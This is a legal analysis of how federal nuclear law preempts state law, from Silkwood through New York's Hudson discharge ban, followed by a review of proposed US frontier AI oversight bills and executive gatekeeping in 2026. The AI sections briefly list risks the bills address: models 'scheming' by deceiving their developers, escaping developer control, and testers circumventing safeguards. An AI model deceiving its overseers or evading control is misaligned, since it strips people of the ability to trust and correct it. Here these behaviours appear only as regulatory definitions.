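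Price-Anderson did not cover Silkwood's case because the NRC did not require plutonium processing plants to carry the insurance until 1977. White reasonably used Price-Anderson as evidence of what Congress believed about state lawsuits, but most of that evidence concerned compensation, not punishment. He presumed that punitive damages were available because they had long been part of state law. Kerr-McGee therefore had to show that Congress meant to exclude them, and it could not.

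White then changed the test for radiation injuries. Courts must look for an actual conflict with federal law instead of asking whether the award falls within the federal field. He found no conflict here, because a company can pay both a federal fine and a punitive award.

### The charge of inconsistency

Justice Powell wrote a dissent for all four justices in the minority, and Justice Blackmun wrote another, which Justice Marshall joined. Blackmun argued that the Court had contradicted its own decision of the year before. He reasoned that if a state law is invalid when its purpose is nuclear safety, punitive damages should be the clearest example, because their purpose, as the trial judge had told the jury, is to change how nuclear companies behave.

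The award was 100 times the maximum federal fine for a single violation. The judge had told jurors that federal standards did not bind them. Blackmun pointed out that a company that met the federal standard might face larger and larger awards until it adopted the jury's standard. He added that Congress had thought reactor safety too complicated for state experts, yet a lay jury could now set the rules. Powell noted that the autopsy found 8.8 nanocuries of plutonium in Silkwood's body, below the federal limit of 40 for nuclear workers.

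Blackmun would have allowed compensatory damages, since their purpose is to make up for an injury, and barred only punitive damages. This fits the 1983 decision better than White's approach does, but it also required Blackmun to rely on a purpose test, which he had criticized in that case.

White admitted that there was "tension" between exclusive federal safety regulation and state damages, and attributed it to Congress. The two differ in practice, though. A state regulator can stop a plant from operating before anyone is hurt, whereas a jury can act only after an injury and can only make the company pay. That is a good reason to treat compensation differently from regulation, but a much weaker defense of $10 million in punitive damages. The difference could also matter for liability for AI harm.

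The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Tenth Circuit, which set aside the award and ordered a new trial. The parties settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

### Damages after Silkwood

*Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) involved a worker who fell from a scaffold at a federally owned, privately run uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. Ohio gave injured workers an extra payment if their employer had broken a state safety rule. The Supreme Court allowed the payment, mainly because a federal statute lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal property. It reasoned that Congress could accept the incidental pressure such payments put on an employer without letting states regulate the plant directly.

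Congress changed the Price-Anderson system later that year. A lawsuit over a nuclear incident is now a federal claim, which the defendant can move to federal court. The court still applies the law of the state where the incident happened, except where that law is inconsistent with the liability provisions of Price-Anderson.

The 1988 law also bars punitive damages against anyone whose liability for the incident the United States has agreed to pay. Blackmun had warned that after a large accident the government, as the insurer, might have to pay punitive damages, so taxpayers would bear a punishment meant for the company. The ban does not cover companies without such an agreement, so *Silkwood* still matters for them.

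State law now has less influence over these lawsuits than *Silkwood* suggests. Several federal appeals courts, including the Third Circuit in litigation over Three Mile Island, have held that federal radiation limits define the care a nuclear company owes its neighbors. In those courts, a company that stays within the limits will usually win, even if a jury thinks the limits are too lax. The Tenth Circuit was more favorable to plaintiffs in *Cook v. Rockwell International Corp.* (2015). Its opinion, written by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, let landowners near a Colorado plutonium plant pursue an ordinary state nuisance claim without proving a "nuclear incident" as Price-Anderson defines it.

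### A whistleblower and the effect test

Vera English worked in a laboratory at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. She complained to managers and the NRC that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When her complaints had no effect, she left some contamination on a table and marked it with red tape to prove her point. The company accused her of knowingly failing to clean it up, moved her out of the laboratory and later fired her.

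A federal law protected nuclear whistleblowers, but the Labor Department dismissed Vera English's complaint because she had missed the 30-day deadline. She then sued General Electric under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The company argued that her claim fell within nuclear safety, a field reserved for the federal government.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990). Blackmun, this time writing for the Court, explained that the field was defined partly by a state's purpose in passing a law, as in the California case, and partly by the law's effect. A state law could be invalid, whatever its purpose, if it had a "direct and substantial effect" on the decisions that people who build or operate nuclear facilities make about radiological safety levels.

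English's claim had some effect on nuclear safety, since a company that must pay for mistreating whistleblowers might run a cleaner laboratory to avoid the problem. But that effect was too remote to bring the claim within the federal field. The law of emotional distress applies to every employer, and General Electric could comply by treating English decently, without changing how it handled uranium.

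Blackmun also compared her claim with Silkwood's. The Court had already allowed large awards for radiation injuries, which would influence safety decisions much more than awards for retaliation. It would have been odd to let people sue over radiation injuries but not over retaliation for reporting the hazards.

The comparison with *Silkwood* helped English's claim, but *Silkwood* itself would fail the test that *English* introduced, since a $10 million award for letting plutonium escape appears to have a direct and substantial effect on safety decisions. The best explanation is that damages for radiation injuries are an exception, because there is evidence that Congress wanted to keep them.

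The Court announced the effect test in a case that a worker won, but lower courts have often used it against people relying on state law. Karas (2025), in *Holtec International v. The State of New York*, collected several examples:

- A glider pilot sued Duke Energy after staff at a nuclear plant reported his flight to the police, who arrested him. The Fourth Circuit rejected the claim because liability could affect how plants respond to security threats.
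- A nuclear worker in Minnesota claimed that his employer had discriminated against him because it believed he was an alcoholic. A federal court held that state disability law could not apply, because it would have forced the company to choose between liability and giving him unrestricted access to protected areas.
- Vermont required a nuclear operator to pay into a clean energy fund as a condition of building storage for used fuel. The Federal Circuit found that the cost could discourage the company from building it.

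The first two cases are fairly easy to reconcile with *English*, because the state claims would have penalized security decisions that federal rules governed. The Vermont case is harder to reconcile, because states can still tax nuclear plants, and almost any large tax could discourage a company from building something that would improve safety.

### Virginia's uranium and federal power over mining

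In the late 1970s, prospectors found the country's largest known uranium deposit, 119 million pounds of ore, under Coles Hill, Virginia. The state legislature imposed a one-year moratorium on uranium mining in 1982. The next year it extended the ban until the state created a permit program, which it has never done.

The company Virginia Uranium sued. It planned to mine the deposit, crush the ore and extract the uranium with chemicals at a nearby mill, and store the leftover tailings near the mine. The NRC regulates the milling and the tailings. But under section 62 of the Act, its power over source material begins only "after removal from its place of deposit in nature", and the NRC has long understood this to exclude conventional mining on private land.

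The company therefore argued that Virginia had banned mining because it was worried about radiation from mills and tailings, which the federal government regulates. It did not claim that the federal government regulated mining itself. The case was at an early stage, so Virginia had not yet offered evidence of another motive, and the justices had to decide whether motive mattered.

Six of the nine justices ruled for Virginia in 2019, but they could not agree on one opinion. FindLaw's text contains three opinions, each supported by three justices.

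Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh, relied mainly on the Act's text. Congress had given the NRC authority over nearly every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, but not over mining on private land. If a state was unwilling to allow mining, Congress had let the federal government buy or seize the land and then control mining there. Gorsuch also objected that, under the company's reading, neither the states nor the NRC could protect people from the special radiation hazards of a uranium mine.

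Gorsuch argued that courts in field preemption cases generally consider what a state did, not why. He asked how many legislators would need an improper motive before it counted against the state. He added that legislators would learn to hide their motives if courts regularly examined them.

Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed that the ban was valid whatever Virginia's reasons, because it applied to an activity that only states regulate. She thought Gorsuch's broader criticism of looking into motives went beyond what the case required. She also pointed out that the ban did not regulate milling, so if miners found a similar deposit in North Carolina, they could still send the ore to a mill in Virginia.

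Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Breyer and Alito. He agreed that states could regulate the safety of mining, but said Virginia could not use this power to prevent milling because it distrusted the NRC's rules. Roberts compared the ban with a California law on the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court had unanimously struck down that law as it applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because California was using its control over sales to regulate how they operated. He warned that under the majority's rule, a state could undermine federal nuclear policy as long as it was not "boneheaded enough" to put its real purpose in the statute.

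Ginsburg's position seems the most persuasive. The dissent is right that a state can use one power to achieve something it could not do directly. But every ban on an early stage of production prevents the later stages, and federal regulation of a mill does not entitle anyone to ore to process there. California's moratorium had similarly prevented reactors from operating.

The justices also disagreed less about motive than the tone of their opinions suggests. Gorsuch, Ginsburg and Roberts all accepted that courts might examine a state's purpose when it regulates an activity close to the NRC's core powers, such as building a reactor. They differed over whether courts can do so when the state regulates something else. Six justices thought they could not, at least for an activity like mining that Congress left to the states.

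Ginsburg also noted, according to the Supreme Court syllabus, that the Court had not struck down a state law because of its purpose in the California case, *Silkwood* or *English*. The Court had described the purpose test but had never used it to invalidate a law.

### When lower courts look for a motive

Lower courts had used it, and two of their decisions show why Roberts wanted to keep it.

In the 1990s, the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians agreed to lease part of its reservation in Utah to a group of utilities that wanted to store used nuclear fuel there. Utah opposed the project and passed a series of laws to obstruct it. One limited counties' power to provide the site with services such as police, fire protection and garbage collection. Another removed shareholders' limited liability, which normally protects them from having to pay a company's debts.

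Local services and company law are ordinarily state subjects, but the Tenth Circuit held in *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004) that Utah could not use them to regulate radiation hazards. The court also rejected the idea that preemption depended on calculating the exact cost of Utah's laws to the utilities.

Roberts complained that neither of the other opinions in *Virginia Uranium* explained what should happen in a case like this, but Ginsburg's reasoning probably provides an answer. She described the preempted laws as those that apply to federally licensed activities and result from concern about their radiological safety. Utah's laws singled out the storage of used fuel, which needs an NRC license, unlike the mining that Virginia banned. The harder case would be a general law on county services that happened to leave a nuclear site without a fire department.

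The dispute over the Vermont Yankee reactor raised the question of motive more directly. Vermont had required the legislature's approval for the plant to operate after March 2012, and the state Senate voted against granting it in 2010. The NRC renewed the plant's license for 20 years in 2011. Entergy, the owner, sued, and in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee LLC v. Shumlin* (2013) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed a trial court's ruling that the Atomic Energy Act preempted Vermont's laws.

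Vermont said it was concerned about energy planning and economics, which would have been legitimate reasons under the 1983 decision. But recordings of the legislature's work undermined that claim. In passages that Karas quotes, one speaker proposed, "let's find another word for safety". Another explained that only the federal government was allowed to think about safety issues, "and we carefully don't use that word here". The Second Circuit found a consistent effort to disguise the real purpose of the laws.

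These remarks support both sides of the argument over whether courts should examine legislators' motives. If courts didn't, Vermont could have closed a federally licensed reactor over safety while citing economic reasons. But the legislators were choosing their words carefully because they knew a court might read them, and Gorsuch expected inquiries into motive to encourage this. A legislature that was more discreet about its safety concerns might have passed the same laws and won in court.

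Entergy announced two weeks after the ruling that it would close the plant anyway, for economic reasons. The plant shut down at the end of 2014.

### New York's ban on discharges into the Hudson

The most recent major test concerns Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant on the Hudson River north of New York City. Its owner, Holtec, planned to treat the plant's radioactive water and release it into the river, but treatment cannot practically remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. According to the court record, the estimated radiation exposure from the plant's liquid releases was about one-thousandth of the federal limit of 25 millirem.

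State Senator Pete Harckham introduced a bill in February 2023 to ban all radiological discharges into state waters. Its supporting memorandum mentioned drinking water and health as well as property values. By May he was sponsoring a new bill about discharges from decommissioned plants into the Hudson, with a memorandum that discussed only economic harm. The final law's findings likewise concern real estate and local development, and the law bans such discharges "to the extent not subject to preemption by federal law". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in August 2023, and Holtec sued the following year.

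Judge Karas used a two-part test that a federal court in Minnesota had developed in 2023 to combine *Virginia Uranium* with *English*. Under the first part, a state law that regulates an activity reserved to the NRC in section 274(c) is invalid if its purpose is nuclear safety. Under the second, a state law is invalid if it has a direct and substantial effect on safety decisions, whatever its purpose and whatever activity it regulates.

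The Hudson is not an "ocean or sea", so the provision on disposal at sea did not apply. But subsection (c) also covers the disposal of material that the NRC considers hazardous enough to need a federal license. New York argued that such weak radioactivity was not a hazard. Karas replied that the provision applies whenever disposal needs a license, even if the radioactivity is within the safety limits.

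Holtec argued that the economic explanation was a pretext, because property values would fall only if people feared radiation. The sponsors had more or less admitted the connection, and one said that news of the release had caused "panic". Karas accepted the state's explanation but called the question "a close call". He distinguished New York's legislators, who had openly tried to write a law that the California decision would allow, from Vermont's, who had hidden their concern about safety.

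The law failed the effect test. Holtec could no longer use a disposal method that federal rules allowed. It would have to study the alternatives, choose one, make sure it met NRC requirements and carry it out. The options discussed in the legislature included mixing the water with clay and moving it by truck or train, storing it in vented tanks, and letting it evaporate. New York said all of them were safe. Karas answered that the test concerns the law's effect on decisions about radiological safety, and that Holtec did not have to prove any option was dangerous.

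The result is easy to defend. Minnesota lost in 1971 when it tried to limit a plant's radioactive discharges, and New York went further and banned them. Justice White also wrote in 1983 that a state could not regulate a plant's construction or operation, even for reasons unrelated to safety.

But Karas's reasoning is broader than it needed to be. If it is enough for preemption that a company must find another way to dispose of its waste, then a state's purpose hardly matters in disputes over disposal. New York passed the purpose test, but that did not help it. This is hard to reconcile with subsection (k) of section 274, which leaves states free to regulate for purposes other than radiation protection. A higher court could reach the same result on narrower grounds by stressing that New York had banned only radioactive discharges, so its law applied to the plant's waste because the waste was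 radioactive.

New York asked the Second Circuit to overturn the decision, Goldberg reported in October 2025 in *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*. The judges had not yet heard oral argument in late June 2026, according to Engineering News-Record's *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*.

Holtec has a similar dispute in Massachusetts, where it wants to release water from the closed Pilgrim plant into Cape Cod Bay. The state refused in July 2024. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that Holtec appealed on the grounds that its permit predated the state law protecting the bay and that federal law preempts state decisions about nuclear waste. *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water* (Barnes, 2026) reported in September that the company had lost an appeal.

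Massachusetts based its restrictions on two laws that it did not write specifically for radioactive water. *In the Matter of Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC* (MassDEP, 2025) explains that the state treated the water as industrial wastewater under its clean water law, and that the bay is an ocean sanctuary under another state law. Massachusetts therefore has a better claim than New York to a purpose other than radiation protection, which could matter in federal court. But Cape Cod Bay is part of the ocean, and subsection (c) expressly reserves the regulation of disposal at sea to the NRC.

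### The boundary in late 2026

A court deciding whether a state has entered the federal field would now probably work through these questions:

1. **Does federal law regulate the activity?** If not, as with conventional uranium mining on private land, the state can regulate it for any reason, including fear of radiation.
2. **Is someone seeking damages for a radiation injury?** If so, the court looks for a conflict with federal law and applies the Price-Anderson rules, which may make federal radiation limits decisive.
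3. **Is the state regulating an activity reserved to the NRC?** If so, the court can examine the state's purpose, and a safety purpose makes the law invalid unless Congress has given the state that power.
4. **Does the state law directly and substantially affect decisions about radiological safety?** If so, it is invalid even if its purpose is economic.

The first answer is the most secure, because six justices agreed on it in *Virginia Uranium* in 2019. The fourth is the least secure, because the Supreme Court has never struck down a law under the effect test and has not explained how large an effect must be. The two opinions supporting the result in *Virginia Uranium* emphasized the activity a state regulates, but they did not discuss how the effect test fits with that emphasis.

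Suppose New York loses its appeal and replaces the ban with a compensation law. Under this law, Holtec may release the water but must pay riverside homeowners for any loss in property value the release causes. The homeowners do not have to show that any tritium reached their land, and they cannot receive punitive damages.

New York would rely on *Silkwood*. The law compensates people for a loss without prohibiting anything, and the Supreme Court has accepted that compensation may influence how a nuclear company behaves. The state's economic purpose would also be more convincing than before, since the money would go to the people who suffered the economic harm.

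Holtec would answer that these homeowners lost money because buyers fear radiation, not because radiation harmed them. If the payments cost more than trucking the water away, the company will use trucks, and the law will have the same effect as the ban that Karas struck down. Price-Anderson might not help the homeowners either. A court could decide that a fall in prices without contamination is not the kind of property damage the Act covers. Even if the Act covers such a loss, a court that uses federal radiation limits as the standard of care would probably find that Holtec had done nothing wrong.

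The law would probably be preempted, because it would make Holtec pay for using one federally permitted method of disposal. A homeowner who sued over the same loss under the state's general nuisance law would have a better chance of avoiding preemption, since that law applies to smells and noise as well as radiation. But if enough homeowners sued and won, Holtec would have to pay just as much.

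## Registration, evaluation and licensing in US frontier AI bills

No federal statute requires an AI company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to supervise these models, but Congress had not enacted any of them by early December 2026. The two main bills, S. 2938 of 2025 and H.R. 9925 of 2026, apply to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

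The bills differ most in what a federal agency could do with the information it collects. Under a registration law, a company files its details and can then continue its work. Evaluation produces findings about a model, and Congress has to decide whether a bad finding should block the model's release. Under a licensing law, the company needs approval, which the agency can refuse. S. 2938 would make evaluation compulsory, and H.R. 9925 would combine registration with evaluation by private firms. Neither bill would require a license for a model or its developer.

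### Compulsory testing under S. 2938

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would have the Energy Department test frontier models. The department runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, and it descends from the part of the AEC that did not become the NRC. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee.

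The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a frontier model for commercial use, from the time they take steps to start training it. It sets no minimum revenue, so a small company that substantially modified another company's frontier model would have the same duties as the company that built it.

Those duties are to take part in the department's testing program and to hand over, on request, whatever the program needs. The department could ask for source code, training data, details of the model's design, and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets because anyone with them and enough computers can run the model.

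Nobody could deploy a frontier model without meeting both duties. Deploying means releasing the model, selling it or otherwise giving outsiders access to it, including by making it open source. The fine for violations is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

S. 2938 would require a developer to take part in the tests, but would not make release depend on the results. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. If government testers got a model to give working instructions for making a nerve agent, a developer that had cooperated with the program could read the report and release the model the next day without violating the bill. It might still hold back for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

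The department would still have some leverage over release. The bill does not define "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing a test. Officials worried about a model could keep asking for more material, and the developer could not lawfully release the model until it complied. They would have a weaker case for making their safety advice binding, since the bill describes the containment measures only as "recommended".

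The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", meaning deceiving the people who design or operate the model. It also covers serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, which a laboratory test could hardly measure. Testers would try to get around a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expect attackers to use. Much of this work would be classified.

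Hawley and Blumenthal designed the program mainly to help Congress decide what to do next. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to suggest any changes needed in federal oversight, such as a new agency, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing.

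The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as AI that can match or exceed humans at most tasks. Those options include "potential nationalization", which is the closest either main bill comes to federal ownership under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, though officials would only study the idea.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deployment has no expiry date of its own, but it depends on a duty to take part in the program, so it would presumably lapse at the same time. The bill has no provision on state law, neither an express preemption clause nor a savings clause.

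### Registration and audits under H.R. 9925

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules, receive companies' reports and license private assessors. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this rulemaking authority as "narrow".

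The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives bill depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
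| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A research company that had spent $5 billion but earned almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to register, even if it had the most capable model.

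Under section 4(k), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement gives the company's names, offices and contact people. A private company must also identify everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has owned that much in the past five years. A public company must identify only owners of at least 50 percent.

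The company would have to renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information changed materially or the company transferred ownership of a model. The Under Secretary would publish a list of companies that had filed. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that this would be the first federal registry of frontier developers.

Section 4(k) is written as a ban, like section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act, but a developer can lift it by filing a form and paying a fee. The Under Secretary would make no finding about safety and could not reject a truthful statement on the grounds that the developer's models were dangerous. The penalty is also small. At $10,000 a day, a developer that never registered would owe $3.65 million a year, or about 1 percent of a large developer's minimum average annual spending on AI. A broader clause allows fines of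 up to $1 million a day for violating any part of section 4, so government lawyers might argue for a larger fine.

### What developers would have to publish and report

A large developer would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

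- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder or theft, that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, whether to release it and whether to use it internally. It would also have to cover the security of the model's weights and the company's response to incidents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days after the bill became law.

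It is unclear how demanding those minimum requirements could be. The bill directs the Under Secretary to address each topic that a framework must cover, but the company identifies its own risk thresholds. The Under Secretary might require only that each framework contain a section on thresholds, or might try to specify the thresholds, which developers would probably challenge in court as going beyond the bill.

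A company would have to follow the framework it published, so a voluntary promise would become an enforceable duty. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. It could therefore relax one of its own limits before explaining why, as long as it still met the federal minimum.

An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had complied with its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the company could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

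Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. These incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Large developers would also send summaries of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Internal use matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. S. 2938's testing program covers such models, but its ban applies only to deployment outside the company.

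### A license for the assessor

H.R. 9925 would license the organizations that assess AI developers, not the developers themselves. An independent verification organization (IVO) would need a license from the Under Secretary before it could assess very large developers. To get one, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assessed achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

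Under the bill's definition, a developer reaches an acceptable level if it has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model with a small chance of causing a disaster could therefore meet the standard if it was useful enough. The Atomic Energy Act's standard of "adequate protection" is equally open to interpretation, but the NRC applies it. Under H.R. 9925, a private firm would make the first judgment about each developer.

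The IVO would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. If, for example, it found the company's safeguards against cyberattacks inadequate and recommended specific improvements, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on that answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included the IVO's opinion.

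The bill does not clearly require the company to make the improvements. It penalizes the company for failing to hire an IVO, denying access or misleading the Under Secretary, but it does not list failing to reach an acceptable level of safety as a violation. The company could meet the deadline by answering that it disagreed and would do nothing. The IVO's criticism would then become public, at least in redacted form, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment. If the IVO thought the failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

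An IVO could lose its license more easily than a developer could lose the right to release a model. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict. But the developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it, and the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, including state-law suits. An injured person could sue only for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through willful misconduct.

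The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client. If no suitable firm applied, or the Under Secretary approved none, very large developers would go without these assessments indefinitely. The sponsors evidently saw this risk, since the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

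### Emergency orders

Section 8 is the only part of H.R. 9925 that would let the federal government stop a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the whole model or only part of its use, for example by blocking certain customers' access until the developer added safeguards. The order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

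The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of risk. The developer would normally have a chance to respond and fix the problem before the order was issued, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

The time limits are strict. Suppose that the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1:

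1. The developer would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing.
2. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide by April 10. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.
3. The provisional order would expire on April 15, after 45 days, unless a final order had replaced it.
4. A final order issued on April 15 would expire on July 14, after 90 days, unless the Secretary renewed it.

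The number of renewals is unlimited, but each lasts at most 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but filing would not suspend the order.

Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A willful violation would be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. These penalties are far heavier than those for failing to register. The prison term matches the ordinary maximum for willfully violating the Atomic Energy Act's ban on unlicensed reactors.

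Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give similar emergency powers to a different department, Homeland Security. On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were about to introduce the bill. It would let the department order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require those companies to build the technical means to do so.

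### State enforcement and state law

H.R. 9925 would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. Those who opted in could receive reports of safety incidents and IVO assessments, and could sue developers for civil penalties and injunctions. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state could not start its own case and would have to pause any already under way. Only the US Attorney General could enforce emergency orders.

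Section 9 would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors and control their own purchases of AI systems. Supporters presented the bill as "a single, clear national standard" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

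### How the July bill narrowed the June draft

H.R. 9925 grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The 269-page draft covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release. H.R. 9925 supplied legislative text for one part of that plan, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported.

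The July bill left out the draft's voluntary testing program, its protections for employees who report violations and its requirement for advance notice of large AI-related layoffs. It also required IVO assessments only for very large developers, while the draft would have required them for all large developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained.

The June draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The state-law provision in Section 9 of H.R. 9925 is narrower, covering only its three subjects, but it no longer has an expiry date.

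In other respects the July bill is stronger. It shortened the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added the registration rule. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC* that the June draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. Section 8 of the July bill comes closer to a veto because it would let the Secretary stop a model, but only to address an imminent catastrophic risk.

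### Earlier proposals for licensing

Some members of Congress had wanted full licensing from the start. In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework for an AI law under which an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have needed programs for managing risks, testing models before release, governing their data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could have audited applicants.

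S. 2938, from the same two senators, is much more cautious. It would set up evidence collection and have the Energy Department recommend licensing requirements, rather than create a license. It is stricter than the framework in one way, in that the government would test the models itself.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a more detailed licensing plan in April 2024. Its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created a federal agency and required permits for the AI systems of greatest concern. Developers of plainly low-risk tools could have used a short form to claim an exemption. The bill was the closest of the early proposals to the Atomic Energy Act because the agency would have judged safety before a company could proceed.

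In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed a review office in the Commerce Department. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), would have covered models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations if they were also accessible to users in the United States and either broadly capable or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber operations. They introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no real chance of passing.

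### Government gatekeeping in 2026

The federal government began to influence the release of frontier models in June 2026, without a licensing statute. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for companies to share some models with the government before release. Officials would assess the models for national security and cybersecurity risks.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Export control law lets the department require licenses for sending sensitive technology abroad. An order under that law can take a model off the market, even though Congress did not write the law as a way to judge whether a product is safe enough for the American public.

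OpenAI, another leading developer, then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners and had told the government about their participation. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. In practice, OpenAI waited much as it would have for a license, though no statute required it to.

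This arrangement lacks the safety findings, hearings and court appeals of nuclear licensing. No comparable statute specifies what a company asked to delay a model "voluntarily" must prove or when it will get an answer. The company may also be reluctant to refuse after seeing another company lose its models to an export order.

Some senators made a similar complaint in August. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) argued that evaluating frontier models properly "requires a statutory framework" and urged the administration to work with Congress on one.

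H.R. 9925 would restrict this kind of gatekeeping. Section 8 would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to limit a model because it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other action taken on that ground. But the restriction depends on the government's reason, so officials who withdrew a model because a foreign adversary might copy it could argue that section 8 did not apply.

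### Bills at the end of 2026

Senator Adam Schiff brought licensing back to Congress on December 3, 2026, when he announced the MONITOR Act in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them, in effect formalizing what the Trump administration was already doing. Like H.R. 9925, the bill relies on IVOs for testing, but developers would also need the government's approval.

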